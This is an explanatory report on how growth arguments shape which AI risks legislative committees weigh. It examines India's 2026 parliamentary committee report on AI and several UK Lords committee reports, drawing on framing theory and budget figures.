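# How economic growth arguments affect which AI risks legislators weigh

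## What is a growth argument, and how could it change which AI risks are weighed?

Legislative committees have written reports on artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2016. They collect evidence, describe the technology's benefits and dangers, and advise governments. Many committees rely on a growth argument, the claim that legislators should judge AI policy mainly by its effect on output, investment, jobs or national competitiveness.

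A growth argument could lead legislators to give less weight to harm, but legislators who make one may neglect harm for other reasons. A committee may pass over a risk because it had little time or few technical staff, or because the risk fell outside its remit (the subject and question it has to examine). Committees can also argue for both growth and strict safeguards in the same report.

### What a committee report can do

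In a committee report, a group of legislators sets out evidence and recommendations. Depending on the legislature, the government may have to respond, but it does not have to follow the recommendations.

India has 24 standing committees, each following one or more ministries. Under the rules of the Lok Sabha, the lower house, their reports rest on "broad consensus", and a member who disagrees may add a note of dissent. The rules give the reports "persuasive value" as "considered advice". The Lok Sabha's *Directions by the Speaker* (2019) require the minister to tell the House every six months how far the ministry has carried out the recommendations. A ministry may decline them and explain why in an "action taken" report, according to Deccan Herald's *What are Parliamentary Committees?*. A researcher complained in Firstpost's *Parliament logjam part 4* that Parliament seldom debates the reports,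 except in passing during debates on bills.

The UK House of Commons has a select committee for each government department. Each committee has up to 11 members, who choose what to investigate, gather written and oral evidence and publish their findings. Some House of Lords committees cover a broad subject permanently, and others examine a single current issue and finish within a year. According to the UK Parliament's *Select Committees* page, the government has agreed to reply to committee reports within two months where possible. That deadline is a convention. When an MP complained that the health department had not replied, the Chair of the Commons said there was "no power to compel" a reply, according to Hansard's *Point of Order*.

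A committee report in the US House of Representatives usually accompanies a bill and explains it to the members who will vote. House rules and statutes say the report must include a budget estimate and, where a bill places duties on companies or states, the direct cost of those duties and an assessment of their costs and benefits (Hudiburg and Davis 2022, *House Committee Reports*). The committee must also explain any preemption, meaning that the federal law would override state laws on the same subject. Courts and executive departments later use these reports to work out what a law means, according to THOMAS, a former website of the Library of Congress. These requirements do not apply to the reports that congressional task forces and working groups have written about AI, because those reports accompany no bill.

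The European Parliament cannot propose laws, a right that belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive. When the Commission proposes one, the responsible committee appoints a member as rapporteur to draft Parliament's report on it, according to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*. This report shapes Parliament's position on binding legislation. A committee can also draft a legislative-initiative report, which asks the Commission to propose a law and needs the votes of a majority of all members, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Powers of the European Parliament*. The Commission may refuse, but it has had to reply within three months and give detailed reasons, according to *The European Parliament as legislator*. Parliament approved a revised agreement with the Commission by 446 votes to 100, with 72 abstentions. The agreement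 promises better follow-up to such requests, according to the European Parliament's *A new agreement for relations between Parliament and the Commission* (2026). The two presidents signed it on 28 April, according to the European Commission's *Commission and European Parliament sign agreement fostering closer partnership* (2026).

### Frames, and the growth frame

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects some of its features as the problem and so favours some solutions. In the standard account, *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) wrote that a communicator who frames an issue selects "some aspects of a perceived reality" and makes them more salient, meaning easier for the audience to notice, understand or remember. Frames in this account define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. In Entman's example, American journalists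 during the cold war presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as its cause, their aggression as the moral offence, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

What a writer omits can matter as much as what the writer includes. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the choice was described this way, 72 percent chose the certain option. When other participants read the same choice described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme, only 22 percent chose it.

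Entman also describes how, before the 1991 Gulf War, American politicians argued hard about whether to attack Iraq at once or try sanctions first. Almost none of them argued for negotiation, so that option was missing from the debate in the news. A committee can likewise argue hard about how to speed up the use of AI without discussing which uses to forbid.

In a growth frame, missed economic benefit is the main problem that AI policy must solve. Talk of "innovation" or "competitiveness" is a variant of this frame. The table compares the growth frame with one that puts risk first, using Entman's four functions of framing.

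| Function | Growth frame | Risk-first frame |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The country misses the economic gains from AI | AI systems harm people |
| Cause | Too little investment or skill, or burdensome rules | Companies lack a duty or a reason to prevent harm |
| Moral judgment | Falling behind other countries is a failure of government | Exposing people to avoidable harm is wrong |
| Remedy | Fund research, train workers, keep rules light | Test systems, assign duties, compensate victims |

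Real policy documents mix frames. Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, examined 49 AI policy documents published from 2016 to 2018 in the United States and the EU, which then included the UK. Governments, international organisations, consultancies and think tanks wrote most of them, but legislators wrote a few, including a 2016 report by the Commons Science and Technology Committee, a 2017 European Parliament report on robotics and a 2018 House of Lords report.

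Ulnicane looked for two frames. In the economic growth frame, technology is meant to raise output, productivity and competitiveness, and governments support it with research money and skilled workers. This has been the usual way to justify technology policy since the 1950s and 1960s, and it comes with the assumption that new technology does good. In the societal challenges frame, technology should serve goals such as better health, clean energy and less poverty. Supporters of this frame accept that technology can also damage health, equality and the environment.

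Ulnicane found both frames in the documents, often side by side. A UK parliamentary group's paper included an estimate that AI would add £140 billion to the British economy by 2034, and the Commission warned in 2018 that European industry "cannot miss the train". Authors also expected AI to help with chronic disease, road deaths and climate change. They hardly ever asked whether economic growth and these social goals were compatible, or which should take priority if they conflicted.

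These authors presented AI as a source of wealth in one frame and a cure for social ills in the other, and in neither frame was AI itself the problem. A document could therefore look balanced because it had both an economic and a social purpose, yet give little room to the harm that AI might do. Ulnicane studied stated purposes and did not measure the treatment of risks, so the study does not show how often this happened.

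Zhumadilov's *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence*, a newer project covering more countries, applies Entman's four functions to the national AI strategies of 86 countries, published from 2017 to 2026. Preliminary results show that a strategy usually combines several frames, and that the most common emphasis is building national capacity. Governments wrote these strategies, and committees may write differently.

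Both projects are also limited because, as Entman pointed out in 1993, finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone. Readers bring their own beliefs, and legislators have more practice than most at resisting other people's framing. Testing whether growth arguments change what legislators attend to requires experiments and studies of what they say and write.

### Which harms, and who pays for them

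Safety here means preventing several different kinds of harm from AI systems. Everyday harm comes from errors and bias in ordinary use, as when a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan. Misuse is deliberate harm, as when a fraudster clones a voice or a criminal uses a model to break into a network. Systemic risk arises when many organisations depend on the same technology, so that one fault spreads, or when many separately harmless uses add up to damage. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" more narrowly, for risks from the most capable general-purpose models.) Catastrophic risk covers accidents or attacks that could kill very many people, and the loss of human control over AI systems.

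These distinctions matter because a committee can take one kind of harm seriously and drop another. Everyday harm is fairly easy to include in a growth argument, since customers who distrust a product will not buy it. Catastrophic risk is hard to include because there are no past cases from which to estimate its cost, and its victims may have no connection with the product.

Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm. With AI, the usual dispute is whether that duty falls on the developer, which builds the model or system, or on the deployer, which puts it to use.

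### Where a growth frame could change the weighing

A growth argument could change how a committee treats risk at several points between its appointment and its recommendations. The routes below are hypotheses, and evidence from a committee's record can count for or against each one.

A committee's question is set before it hears any evidence. A committee that asks how the country can gain most from AI will tend to treat risks as obstacles to that gain, while one that asks how to protect people from AI will treat the same risks as its subject. Legislators do not always choose the question. Commons committees do, but Indian standing committees take up long-term policy documents when the presiding officer of either house refers them, and a European Parliament committee needs permission from the Conference of Presidents to write a report on its own initiative (European Parliament, 2025). When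 the question comes from outside, the committee may have inherited its framing. If a committee with a growth remit still examined a serious risk in depth, that would be evidence against this effect.

The question also affects which witnesses seem worth hearing. For an inquiry into growth, the obvious ones are companies, investors and economic ministries. People whom a system has harmed are harder to find and less likely to volunteer. The Lok Sabha's directions let committees hear experts or "interested parties", on the committee's initiative or at the witness's request, but witnesses who ask to appear must first submit written memoranda. That suits organisations with policy staff. Ulnicane notes a similar danger in public consultation, where the best-resourced participants can capture the discussion. A long list of company witnesses is weak evidence of capture, since companies know most about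 their own systems. Whether the committee used what other witnesses told it is better evidence.

Growth arguments may also change which risks are weighed because growth is easier to express in money than many harms are. If a committee prints a forecast of £140 billion in one paragraph and "concerns about bias" in the next, a minister drawing up a budget will give the forecast more weight. Legislative procedure can add to this imbalance. The US rules cover the benefits of a new duty as well as its costs, but a company can price the staff it needs to comply far more easily than anyone can price an accident that did not happen. In the EU, if the Commission refuses a request for legislation, it must respond to Parliament's concerns about the "cost of non-Europe", broadly what Europeans lose when the EU does not act. This puts a price on inaction too, so money estimates need not favour fewer rules.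 Readers can test for the imbalance by checking whether a committee attached any figure to a harm, even a rough count of cases, and whether it questioned the growth forecasts as closely as the warnings.

Growth arguments also affect how safeguards are described. Ulnicane found that policy documents tend to present regulation as a burden, and cites the 2018 Lords report for the claim that AI rules could reduce innovation and competitiveness in British industry. Commission documents were the main exception, presenting a solid ethical and legal framework as a European advantage in global competition. This view is more favorable to safeguards, but it still ranks them by their contribution to growth. By that measure, a rule that protects people who never buy a product ranks below one that makes customers trust it. If evidence emerged that trust did not raise sales, the argument for either rule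 would weaken.

A risk can still drop out at the last stage, when a committee writes its recommendations, if the wording is vague. A committee may describe a danger carefully and then ask the government to "monitor" it or to "strike a balance", while the same report asks a named ministry to spend a stated sum on computing power. A growth argument would explain the difference if members feared that a firm rule would drive investment away. The need for agreement would explain it equally well, because India's committees work by broad consensus and vague wording lets members who disagree about regulation sign the same report. Whatever the cause, a minister can easily accept a vague recommendation without changing anything.

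### A four-step check

Counting how often a committee mentions risk would not show which of these things happened. Entman similarly objected to researchers who add up positive and negative statements in a text as if each had equal influence. A four-step check instead follows one risk through a report and records how far the committee took it. To illustrate the steps, suppose that hospitals use software to rank emergency patients by urgency, and that it underrates the urgency of patients who speak the national language poorly.

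1. The committee raises the risk. One sentence in its chapter on health says that such software "may disadvantage some groups".
2. The committee examines the risk with evidence. It hears from a hospital that compared 4,000 of the software's rankings with those of its nurses, and it prints the error rate for each language group.
3. The committee makes the risk the subject of a recommendation. It writes that "the government should ensure that triage software is fair".
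4. The committee names a duty, an actor and a date. It recommends that the health regulator require every hospital, from 1 March of the following year, to publish these error rates before it uses the software.

The steps can happen out of order. Committees sometimes recommend action on a risk for which they heard no evidence, and the check records that as a gap at the second step. A committee may also stop at the second step for a good reason, because it found that the danger was small. A low score is therefore a reason to look for an explanation in the report before blaming the growth argument. A high score doesn't mean that the government did anything.

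The check is more useful when a reader also applies it to growth proposals. Suppose a committee names actors and dates in its investment proposals but leaves its proposals on harm at the third step. Lack of time or staff cannot easily explain the difference, because the same members wrote both with the same resources. If both sets are equally vague, the committee probably writes vaguely about everything.

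### The case for weighing growth

Growth is a legitimate public good. It pays wages and funds hospitals, and voters hold legislators responsible when it fails. Delay can also harm people, for example if a tool that would have caught a cancer arrives three years late. A legislator who ignored such losses would be doing the job badly. Entman's point about omission applies to every frame, so a risk-first frame can hide these losses just as a growth frame can hide accidents.

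Ulnicane argues that giving priority to growth is a political choice about values, although its supporters often present it as neutral and technical. If so, legislators who choose growth should defend that choice and give some account of what they would give up for it. The argument does not show that growth is the wrong priority, because giving priority to societal challenges is also a political choice about values, as Ulnicane says.

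Arguments from competitiveness need further justification. Ulnicane cites the economist Paul Krugman's objection that countries do not compete as companies do, and that one country can gain from technical advances in another. If he is right, a forecast of higher output is a reason to want AI, but a rival country's progress is not by itself a reason to drop a safeguard. Military uses may be different, because one country's advantage can endanger another.

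Legislators can also divide the work. A business committee may reasonably omit discrimination and catastrophic accidents if an equalities committee covers the first and a science committee covers the second. This justification is weaker for a committee responsible for all AI policy, because nobody else is assigned to weigh the benefits against the harms.

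## How did India's parliamentary committee weigh AI's benefits and risks?

India's parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology presented its review of AI, *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), to both houses on 30 March. The committee monitors the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. It has 31 seats and is chaired by Nishikant Dubey, a member of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party. Its members chose the subject themselves and asked about AI's "impact", which covers harm as well as benefit, rather than only about growth.

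The committee made the growth argument from the first page of its report, calling AI a powerful means to overcome "traditional developmental constraints". It included forecasts that AI would add up to $500 billion to India's GDP by 2025 and $967 billion to the economy by 2035, and would create 4.7 million technology jobs by 2027. It repeated the GDP forecasts in its conclusions without asking whether the one for 2025 had come true, although that year had already ended.

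As part of this argument, the committee warned that some countries are competing to dominate the technology, and that others may only supply data, raw materials and low-paid workers. This risk of dependence is a serious reason for a country that buys most of its advanced technology abroad to build computing capacity at home, but it isn't a reason for or against safety rules.

In the same opening paragraphs, the committee also mentioned risks, singling out misinformation and the use of AI by the police and in public services. After some 200 pages, largely of ministries' answers to its questions, it set out its conclusions in 29 numbered paragraphs, mostly grouped by ministry.

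### Who gave evidence

The committee named only ministries and government agencies as witnesses in its introduction. According to the minutes in the appendices, it also heard two people from NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry, and two from Amazon Web Services, which rents out the computing power that AI developers need, at its first sitting on 9 January 2025. The chief executive of Bhashini, the government's translation programme, also testified that day.

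The witness lists for the committee's five sittings have 81 entries, with some officials appearing several times. Four of the entries are for witnesses from outside government, who all spoke for the technology industry at the first sitting. No academic, trade union, consumer group or person harmed by an AI system testified. Only officials appeared at the four later sittings. On 5 January 2026 the committee heard those responsible for electronics, telecoms, tourism, culture, law, agriculture and sport. On 27 January it heard 13 government bodies in three and a quarter hours, or about 15 minutes each.

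Industry capture is a poor explanation for what the committee wrote, because the committee heard from industry at only one sitting. It depended on ministries, and the electronics ministry attended every sitting. That ministry's tasks include both promoting and regulating the industry, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026). Most of the other ministries came to describe AI tools they were using or planning, so the committee learned much about tools such as chatbots for taxpayers but little about people whom such tools had failed.

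Officials warned the committee about AI's risks, and some went further than its recommendations. In June 2025, home ministry representatives said that India needed to "develop and enforce national standards for AI" to keep algorithms free from bias. They also wanted social media companies to be legally required to use AI to block deepfakes and scams. The committee recommended no bias standard. Its conclusions also leave out some questions its members raised. One question, in January 2026, was about compensating athletes whose talent an AI tool had misjudged, but the final recommendations have no paragraph on sport.

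### What the committee asked for

The table sorts the 29 paragraphs by the strongest request in each. To "be apprised", the committee's usual phrase, means to receive an update.

| Strongest request | Paragraphs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | General remarks on benefits and risks |
| A hope | 12 | That Parliament will soon pass the Digital India Act, a planned replacement for the main internet law |
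| To "be apprised" | 10 | Of the government's progress with AI in farming |
| An action | 5 | That the ministry speed up its rules on deepfakes |

In the other four paragraphs that request an action, the committee asked the electronics ministry to make AI governance cover monitoring and accountability as well as technology, and to finish a framework for fair access to datasets. It urged the government to use AI against illegal immigration. In the last paragraph, it asked for scholarships, research fellowships, data centres and AI laboratories, and for the government to explore a law against misuse. None of the 29 paragraphs specifies a deadline or a sum of money.

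The committee's requests about growth were as vague as its requests about harm. It asked for an update on progress in chips "so as to speed up" development, and hoped that "lot more will be done" to keep pace with other countries. Its request for scholarships gave no number, budget or year. Because the committee was vague about both growth and harm, the growth argument is not needed to explain its wording on risk. Its need for broad consensus is a better explanation, and the published report contains no note of dissent. Ten members attended the half-hour sitting that adopted it.

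Alongside its requests, the committee gave more detailed figures for the government's AI programme than for AI's harms. It reported that the programme offered 38,231 specialised chips at a subsidised price of under 65 rupees an hour, compared with more than 200 elsewhere, and over 10,000 datasets. None of its 29 paragraphs gave the number of victims or the amount of money lost for any harm. On fraud, it recorded that 431 banks had joined a police reporting system, but not how many people had used the system to report a crime. Members had asked about job losses at the first sitting, but the labour ministry never testified, and the recommendations mention job losses only as a fear among farmers.

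Two weeks earlier, in its budget report, the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology had objected that the ministry spent only 32 percent of the money available for its main AI programme in the nine months to December 2025. The comparison with the AI inquiry is not quite fair, because budget reports exist to examine money. But the members knew how to ask for numbers, and the AI inquiry gave them a chance to ask for numbers about harm.

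### How far six risks got

The next table applies the four-step check to six risks. The committee or its chair raised five of them, and the finance ministry described the sixth, the risk that many banks will rely on similar AI models and fail together.

| Risk | Raised? | Examined with evidence? | Subject of a recommendation? | Named duty, actor and date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Yes | In part, from ministries | Yes | Duty and actor, no date |
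| Fraud | Yes | In part, with no figure for losses | Only a request for updates | No |
| Bias | Yes | In part, with no test results | Indirectly | No |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | In part, from the defence ministry | Only a request for an answer | No |
| Banks failing together | Yes | In part, from the finance ministry | No | No |
| Bio-weapons | Only by the chair, in 2025 | No | No | No |

Of the AI risks, deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, video or audio, moved furthest toward regulation. The committee asked how the law defined them and how the government would limit the "mental trauma" they cause, especially to women. The electronics ministry answered that it had drafted rules requiring platforms to label synthetic content and embed data about its origin, with exceptions for routine editing and educational material. The committee was backing the government's own measure, but it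 chose to urge the ministry to bring the rules into effect faster.

The committee was less persistent about intimate images. Members asked how long social media companies took to remove abusive images of women and children after a complaint. The home ministry's answer gave no removal time. It described the ministry's system for sending links to the companies and promised a new centre, Surakshini, which would keep digital fingerprints of known images so that platforms could block them on upload. The committee printed this answer and said it hoped Surakshini would open soon.

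The home ministry described criminals' methods most fully when it discussed fraud. Criminals clone voices, write convincing phishing emails, build fake banking apps and move stolen money through "mule" accounts, which they rent or borrow from other people. Officials also described countermeasures, including a shared registry of suspect accounts and software that the central bank's innovation arm developed to spot them. This evidence was useful, but it did not show how much AI had added to fraud. The committee asked to hear about later developments. It also hoped that the Digital India Act, which the home ministry had presented as the future legal framework for AI, would pass soon.

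Bias came up in several sittings. Members asked in January 2025 how the government handled biased algorithms, and in March whether private lending companies' models were free of bias. The revenue department listed biased data among the risks of its tools. In reply to members, the electronics ministry named research projects, including one to reduce bias and one to build a tool for auditing algorithms. Nobody reported testing any system in use, so the committee had no error rate to publish. The recommendation closest to this issue was to finish the framework for sharing datasets. A fairer supply of data may reduce bias, but it could do so without anyone checking.

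Meanwhile, the committee encouraged uses of AI in which bias could do the most damage. It named police use of AI as a risk in its first paragraph, but later praised the home ministry's tools and hoped they would be expanded. It also urged the government to use AI against illegal immigration, for which the ministry was planning "intelligent traveller profiling", and attached no safeguard to that recommendation. In these passages the committee argued from security rather than economic growth, and in doing so neglected a risk it had itself identified.

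Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person controlling each strike. The defence ministry told the committee that they could reach new areas of the battlefield and reduce casualties among soldiers. It also acknowledged that machine-learning methods do not allow anyone to verify their decisions "and hence are likely to result in unintended outcomes". In response, the committee asked the ministry to explain the "way-out". It sought no limit on such weapons and no requirement for human approval, and it heard no witness on the laws of war or arms control.

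The committee gave less attention to the finance ministry's warning about banks using similar AI models. One mistake in such a model could lead many banks to sell the same assets or refuse the same customers at once. The ministry also warned of growing dependence on a few outside suppliers. After several pages on tax software, the committee asked that the tools be "user friendly" and help prevent fraud. It may have felt able to leave the ministry's concerns to the Reserve Bank of India, which had already appointed a group to design a framework for AI in finance.

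In his opening remarks in January 2025, Dubey listed the creation of bio-weapons among the challenges of AI, along with election manipulation, automated warfare and irreversible changes to the human genome. The 29 paragraphs contain nothing on bio-weapons, the genome or the loss of human control over AI systems. The omission is more likely to result from the committee arranging its work by ministry than from a focus on growth. Catastrophic risks fit poorly into an argument about productivity, but so do autonomous weapons, and the committee gave those a paragraph. Defence officials came to the June sitting and could answer on weapons, whereas no official for health or biotechnology testified. The committee decided whom to call, however, so it could have found a witness.

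### The money for safety

The government's main AI programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 for five years. The committee reprinted the mission's budget in crore (one crore is ten million rupees). The shares below follow from those figures.

| Part of the mission | Budget (crore rupees) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, to build Indian models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
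| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Total | 10,371.92 | 100% |

Compared with safety, the mission budgeted 223 times as much for computing capacity and five times as much for overheads. By early 2026 it had allocated about 1,085 crore rupees in subsidies for computing time alone, which is 53 times the safety budget for all five years.

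The 0.2 percent figure covers only one programme, so it doesn't measure India's whole effort on AI harms. The ministry funds cybersecurity separately, with 255 crore rupees in 2025-26 for the national response agency alone. Safety research also costs less than chips, so equal spending would make no sense. Rules cost the government little because companies pay to comply with them.

The safety budget of 20.46 crore rupees has to cover a wide range of work. The first round paid for eight projects on everyday harms, with subjects such as privacy, bias, explaining a model's decisions and removing data from a trained model. A second call covered labelling AI-generated content, detecting deepfakes, managing risk in public services and testing models under extreme conditions. The new IndiaAI Safety Institute also falls under this budget heading. The government could double the budget by moving less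 than half of one percent of the money for computing capacity, so a larger safety programme would hardly slow the mission down.

The committee asked for the table and printed it, but did not set the sums in it. Its recommendations mention the mission's total budget and list its seven parts, with safety last, without commenting on how the money is divided. The mission has also made slow progress on growth. In the budget report, the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology recorded spending of 19.24 crore in 2024-25 and 256.86 crore in the first nine months of 2025-26, together less than 3 percent of the five-year total. The government gave the mission 1,000 crore for 2026-27, half of what the ministry had requested.

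### "Innovation over Restraint"

On 5 November 2025 the government released the India AI Governance Guidelines. A subcommittee drafted them under an advisory group chaired by the government's principal scientific adviser. They rest on seven principles, or *sutras*: trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, understandable by design, and "safety, resilience and sustainability". They also include a timetable for action and recommendations on infrastructure, skills, regulation, risk, accountability and institutions.

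Most of these principles name something that nearly everyone wants, but "Innovation over Restraint" and "People First" each give one thing priority over another, and the two principles can conflict. If a company wants to release a voice-cloning service before anyone has tested how easily fraudsters could use it, "People First" favours waiting and "Innovation over Restraint" favours release.

The principle's importance depends on how strongly it is read. On a weak reading, the government should leave innovators alone when the case for a restriction is no better than the case against it, which few people would object to. On a strong reading, the regulator must show harm before acting. A regulator can often do that for everyday harms, for example by counting wrongly refused loans, but can hardly do it for a catastrophe that has never happened.

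The committee listed all seven principles but did not ask which reading the government intended or which principle prevails in a conflict. It asked only about the final version of the subcommittee's work. It also repeated the ministry's own description of its policy, asking for details of the "pro-innovative approach to AI Governance to safeguard the interests of our Citizens". Members accepted that safeguarding citizens and favouring innovation were one policy, an assumption they could have tested.

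### The request for a law

The committee's last paragraph is the best evidence that it remained concerned about risk despite its interest in growth. Members noted that several countries had passed "stringent and binding laws" against the misuse of AI, and urged the government to explore a comprehensive law of that kind and age limits on certain platforms. Dubey had hinted at this in January, when he told the news agency ANI that other countries had regulated AI and that "our committee is also concerned", as Asianet Newsable reported.

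This took some independence, because the government had said that India did not need a law covering all sectors at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The committee writes by consensus and had a chair from the governing party, so it was unlikely to contradict that position bluntly. "Explore the possibility" may therefore be a stronger signal than it looks. PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*, an independent digest for legislators, lists four recommendations on building up AI and three on preventing its misuse, which suggests a fairly balanced committee.

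The committee's proposal is narrow because it asks for a law against misuse. Such a law would cover people who commit fraud or make deepfakes, and perhaps the platforms that spread deepfakes. It would not necessarily cover a hospital that buys a faulty diagnostic tool or the company that built the tool. It also would not help the farmers who asked who is liable when AI gives them bad advice, a question the committee reported but did not answer. A misuse law is easy to reconcile with a growth argument because it mostly burdens criminals, whereas duties to test products before sale would fall on the companies whose growth the government wants.

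### What happened afterwards

Ministries must state within three months what action they have taken on a committee's report, so the deadline for this one was the end of June 2026. On the committee's previous budget report, the same ministry accepted eight of 12 recommendations and sent interim replies to the other four, and the final statement reached Parliament almost nine months after the report. A ministry can easily accept requests to "be apprised" because it satisfies them by sending an update.

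The government's public position on legislation changed soon after that deadline. In early July, S. Krishnan, the senior official of the electronics ministry, who had testified at four of the committee's five sittings, told reporters that "we may need to make a new law". According to Kumar (2026), *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, Krishnan said that existing law had dealt with the first problems but that the technology and its threats had since evolved. He gave no timetable. His reasons overlap with the committee's, but this does not show that its report caused the change.

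On 29 July the government told Parliament that its 2026 rules on deepfakes require platforms to label AI-generated content and attach traceable data to it, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). A platform that fails to comply loses its legal protection against liability for what its users post. These requirements are firmer than anything the committee recommended. The government said that whether a chatbot has this legal protection in the first place depends on what service it provides.

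In October the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month and called safety "the most important point", according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He also said industry would have to take the main responsibility for tackling the risks and that legislation alone could not govern AI.

Parliament's committees returned to AI in the same month. The communications committee chose 17 subjects for 2026-27, including safety controls, ethical standards and guardrails for AI, and the regulation of deepfakes, according to Rediff's *Parliamentary Panel To Tackle Social Media, AI, Cybersecurity* (2026). This time the subject explicitly includes safety, which removes one way a focus on growth could narrow an inquiry. The finance committee put AI in the financial sector on its own list of 46 subjects,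 as IANS's *Parliamentary panel on Finance selects 46 subjects* (2026) reported, so its members can now examine the danger of banks failing together. Another committee said it was surprised to find no single written strategy linking India's technology policy with its foreign policy, according to Hindustan Times' *Parliamentary panel asks for a public tech strategy* (2026).

The minister's consultation paper missed its deadline. A month later, in early December, the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The communications committee can ask about the delay when it takes up AI safety, and citing the missed deadline would make its question more specific than most of its requests in March, which did not include dates.

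## Why did committees of the UK Parliament reach different conclusions?

India's communications committee covered AI policy across the whole government in one report. In the UK, committees responsible for communications, science, finance, human rights and business produced at least seven reports on AI between February 2024 and November 2026. These committees worked under the same conventions and heard some of the same witnesses, so comparing their reports helps to show how far a committee's remit affects the risks it weighs. Rob Sherman of Meta, for example, testified to both a Lords inquiry into language models and a later inquiry into human rights. A committee's remit mostly determined which harms it examined, but how firmly it asked for controls seems to have depended more on when it wrote its report.

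### A call for more opportunity

The earliest of the seven is the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The committee, which covers the media, digital and creative industries, asked how these models would develop over the next three years and how the UK should respond. It heard from 41 expert witnesses, reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence and visited Google. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, advised it.

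The committee's main complaint was that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". Members wanted more attention to commercial opportunities, academic research and near-term risks. They feared that the UK would otherwise fall behind and depend on foreign companies for a critical technology. They asked for more computing power, better skills, support for university spin-off companies, and a study of whether the UK should build its own language model.

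Tech Monitor reported that the complaint surprised people in the industry because the government had a reputation for leaving AI companies alone. The government had set up an AI Safety Institute to test models and hosted an international safety summit in November 2023, but had passed no AI law. The committee was asking ministers to shift their attention, since they had few AI rules to loosen.

Companies supplied much of the evidence for supporting innovation. The committee wrote that there were strong domestic and foreign policy arguments for doing so, and cited six submissions. Four came from Google, Meta, Microsoft and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and two from the Market Research Society and the Oxford Internet Institute.

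Members did, however, devote part of a chapter to regulatory capture, in which rules come to favour a few commercial interests over the public. This can happen through lobbying, or when officials lack technical knowledge and rely on a small group of private experts. To prevent it, the committee asked for stronger governance and transparency in the AI Safety Institute and its parent department.

The committee also called for mandatory safety tests of "high-risk high-impact" models and thought it "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. It explained the balance it sought with two examples from the history of the car. An 1865 law required someone to walk in front of motor cars waving a red flag, a rule that soon looked absurd. The seat belt dates from 1885, but British drivers did not have to wear one until 1983.

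### Why the Lords ranked catastrophe low

The Lords committee defined a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in financial damage. It judged such an event unlikely within three years but could not rule it out. It called wider concerns about existential risk, meaning a global threat to human life, "exaggerated". The committee ranked misuse higher because language models were already making existing crimes easier and cheaper.

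The ranking depended partly on the period the committee chose. An event with a 1 percent chance of happening in any given year has about a 3 percent chance of happening within three years, which most people would call unlikely, but about an 18 percent chance within 20 years. Three years is a sensible limit for forecasting a fast-moving market, but governments look much further ahead when they plan for floods or pandemics.

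The committee also recorded a concern that views focused on catastrophic risk were dominating the safety debate, and that these views often came from the companies that had built the models. Andreessen Horowitz warned against a "government-protected cartel" that would owe its position to "speculative claims of AI risk". The Open Markets Institute feared that large companies would distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks".

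These are good reasons to check who benefits from a rule, but weak evidence about how likely the risks are, because a company can profit from a true warning. Andreessen Horowitz also had an interest, since it invests in technology companies that strict rules might burden.

The committee's findings on the technology made its ranking less certain. Members thought there was a realistic possibility that models would make unexpected leaps in ability, which are hard to predict from the resources used to develop the models. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the government's AI taskforce, told them that the computing power used for new models could grow by up to a million times in a decade. The committee also acknowledged that there were no agreed warning signs of a catastrophe, and called this an "intelligence blind spot" that needed immediate attention. Without such signs, no one can be very confident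 that a catastrophe is unlikely.

The Lords examined the risks they ranked low, whereas India's committee left out bio-weapons and the loss of human control. The Lords' chapter on risk has about four pages on near-term security, two on catastrophic risk and two on existential risk. Mandatory tests were also a reasonable precaution, because without them the government could not respond if dangerous capabilities emerged suddenly, which the Lords thought improbable.

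### Companies and creators

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee next examined young technology companies that struggle to expand, in *AI and creative technology scaleups: less talk, more action* (2025). Its notice *UK risks becoming an 'incubator economy'* (2025) warned that the UK could become a country whose start-ups move abroad or sell themselves to foreign buyers. The committee expected this to weaken growth and lead to a loss of talented people. Computer Weekly reported that it also complained of a "spaghetti" of government support schemes that had added to the bureaucracy.

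The inquiry was about companies that fail to grow, so it did not cover harm from AI systems. That division of work is reasonable if another committee covers the harm. When the Lords debated the report in June 2025, one peer saw a "worrying one-sidedness" in the government's AI strategy and spoke of harm to the creative sector, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI and Creative Technologies (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*.

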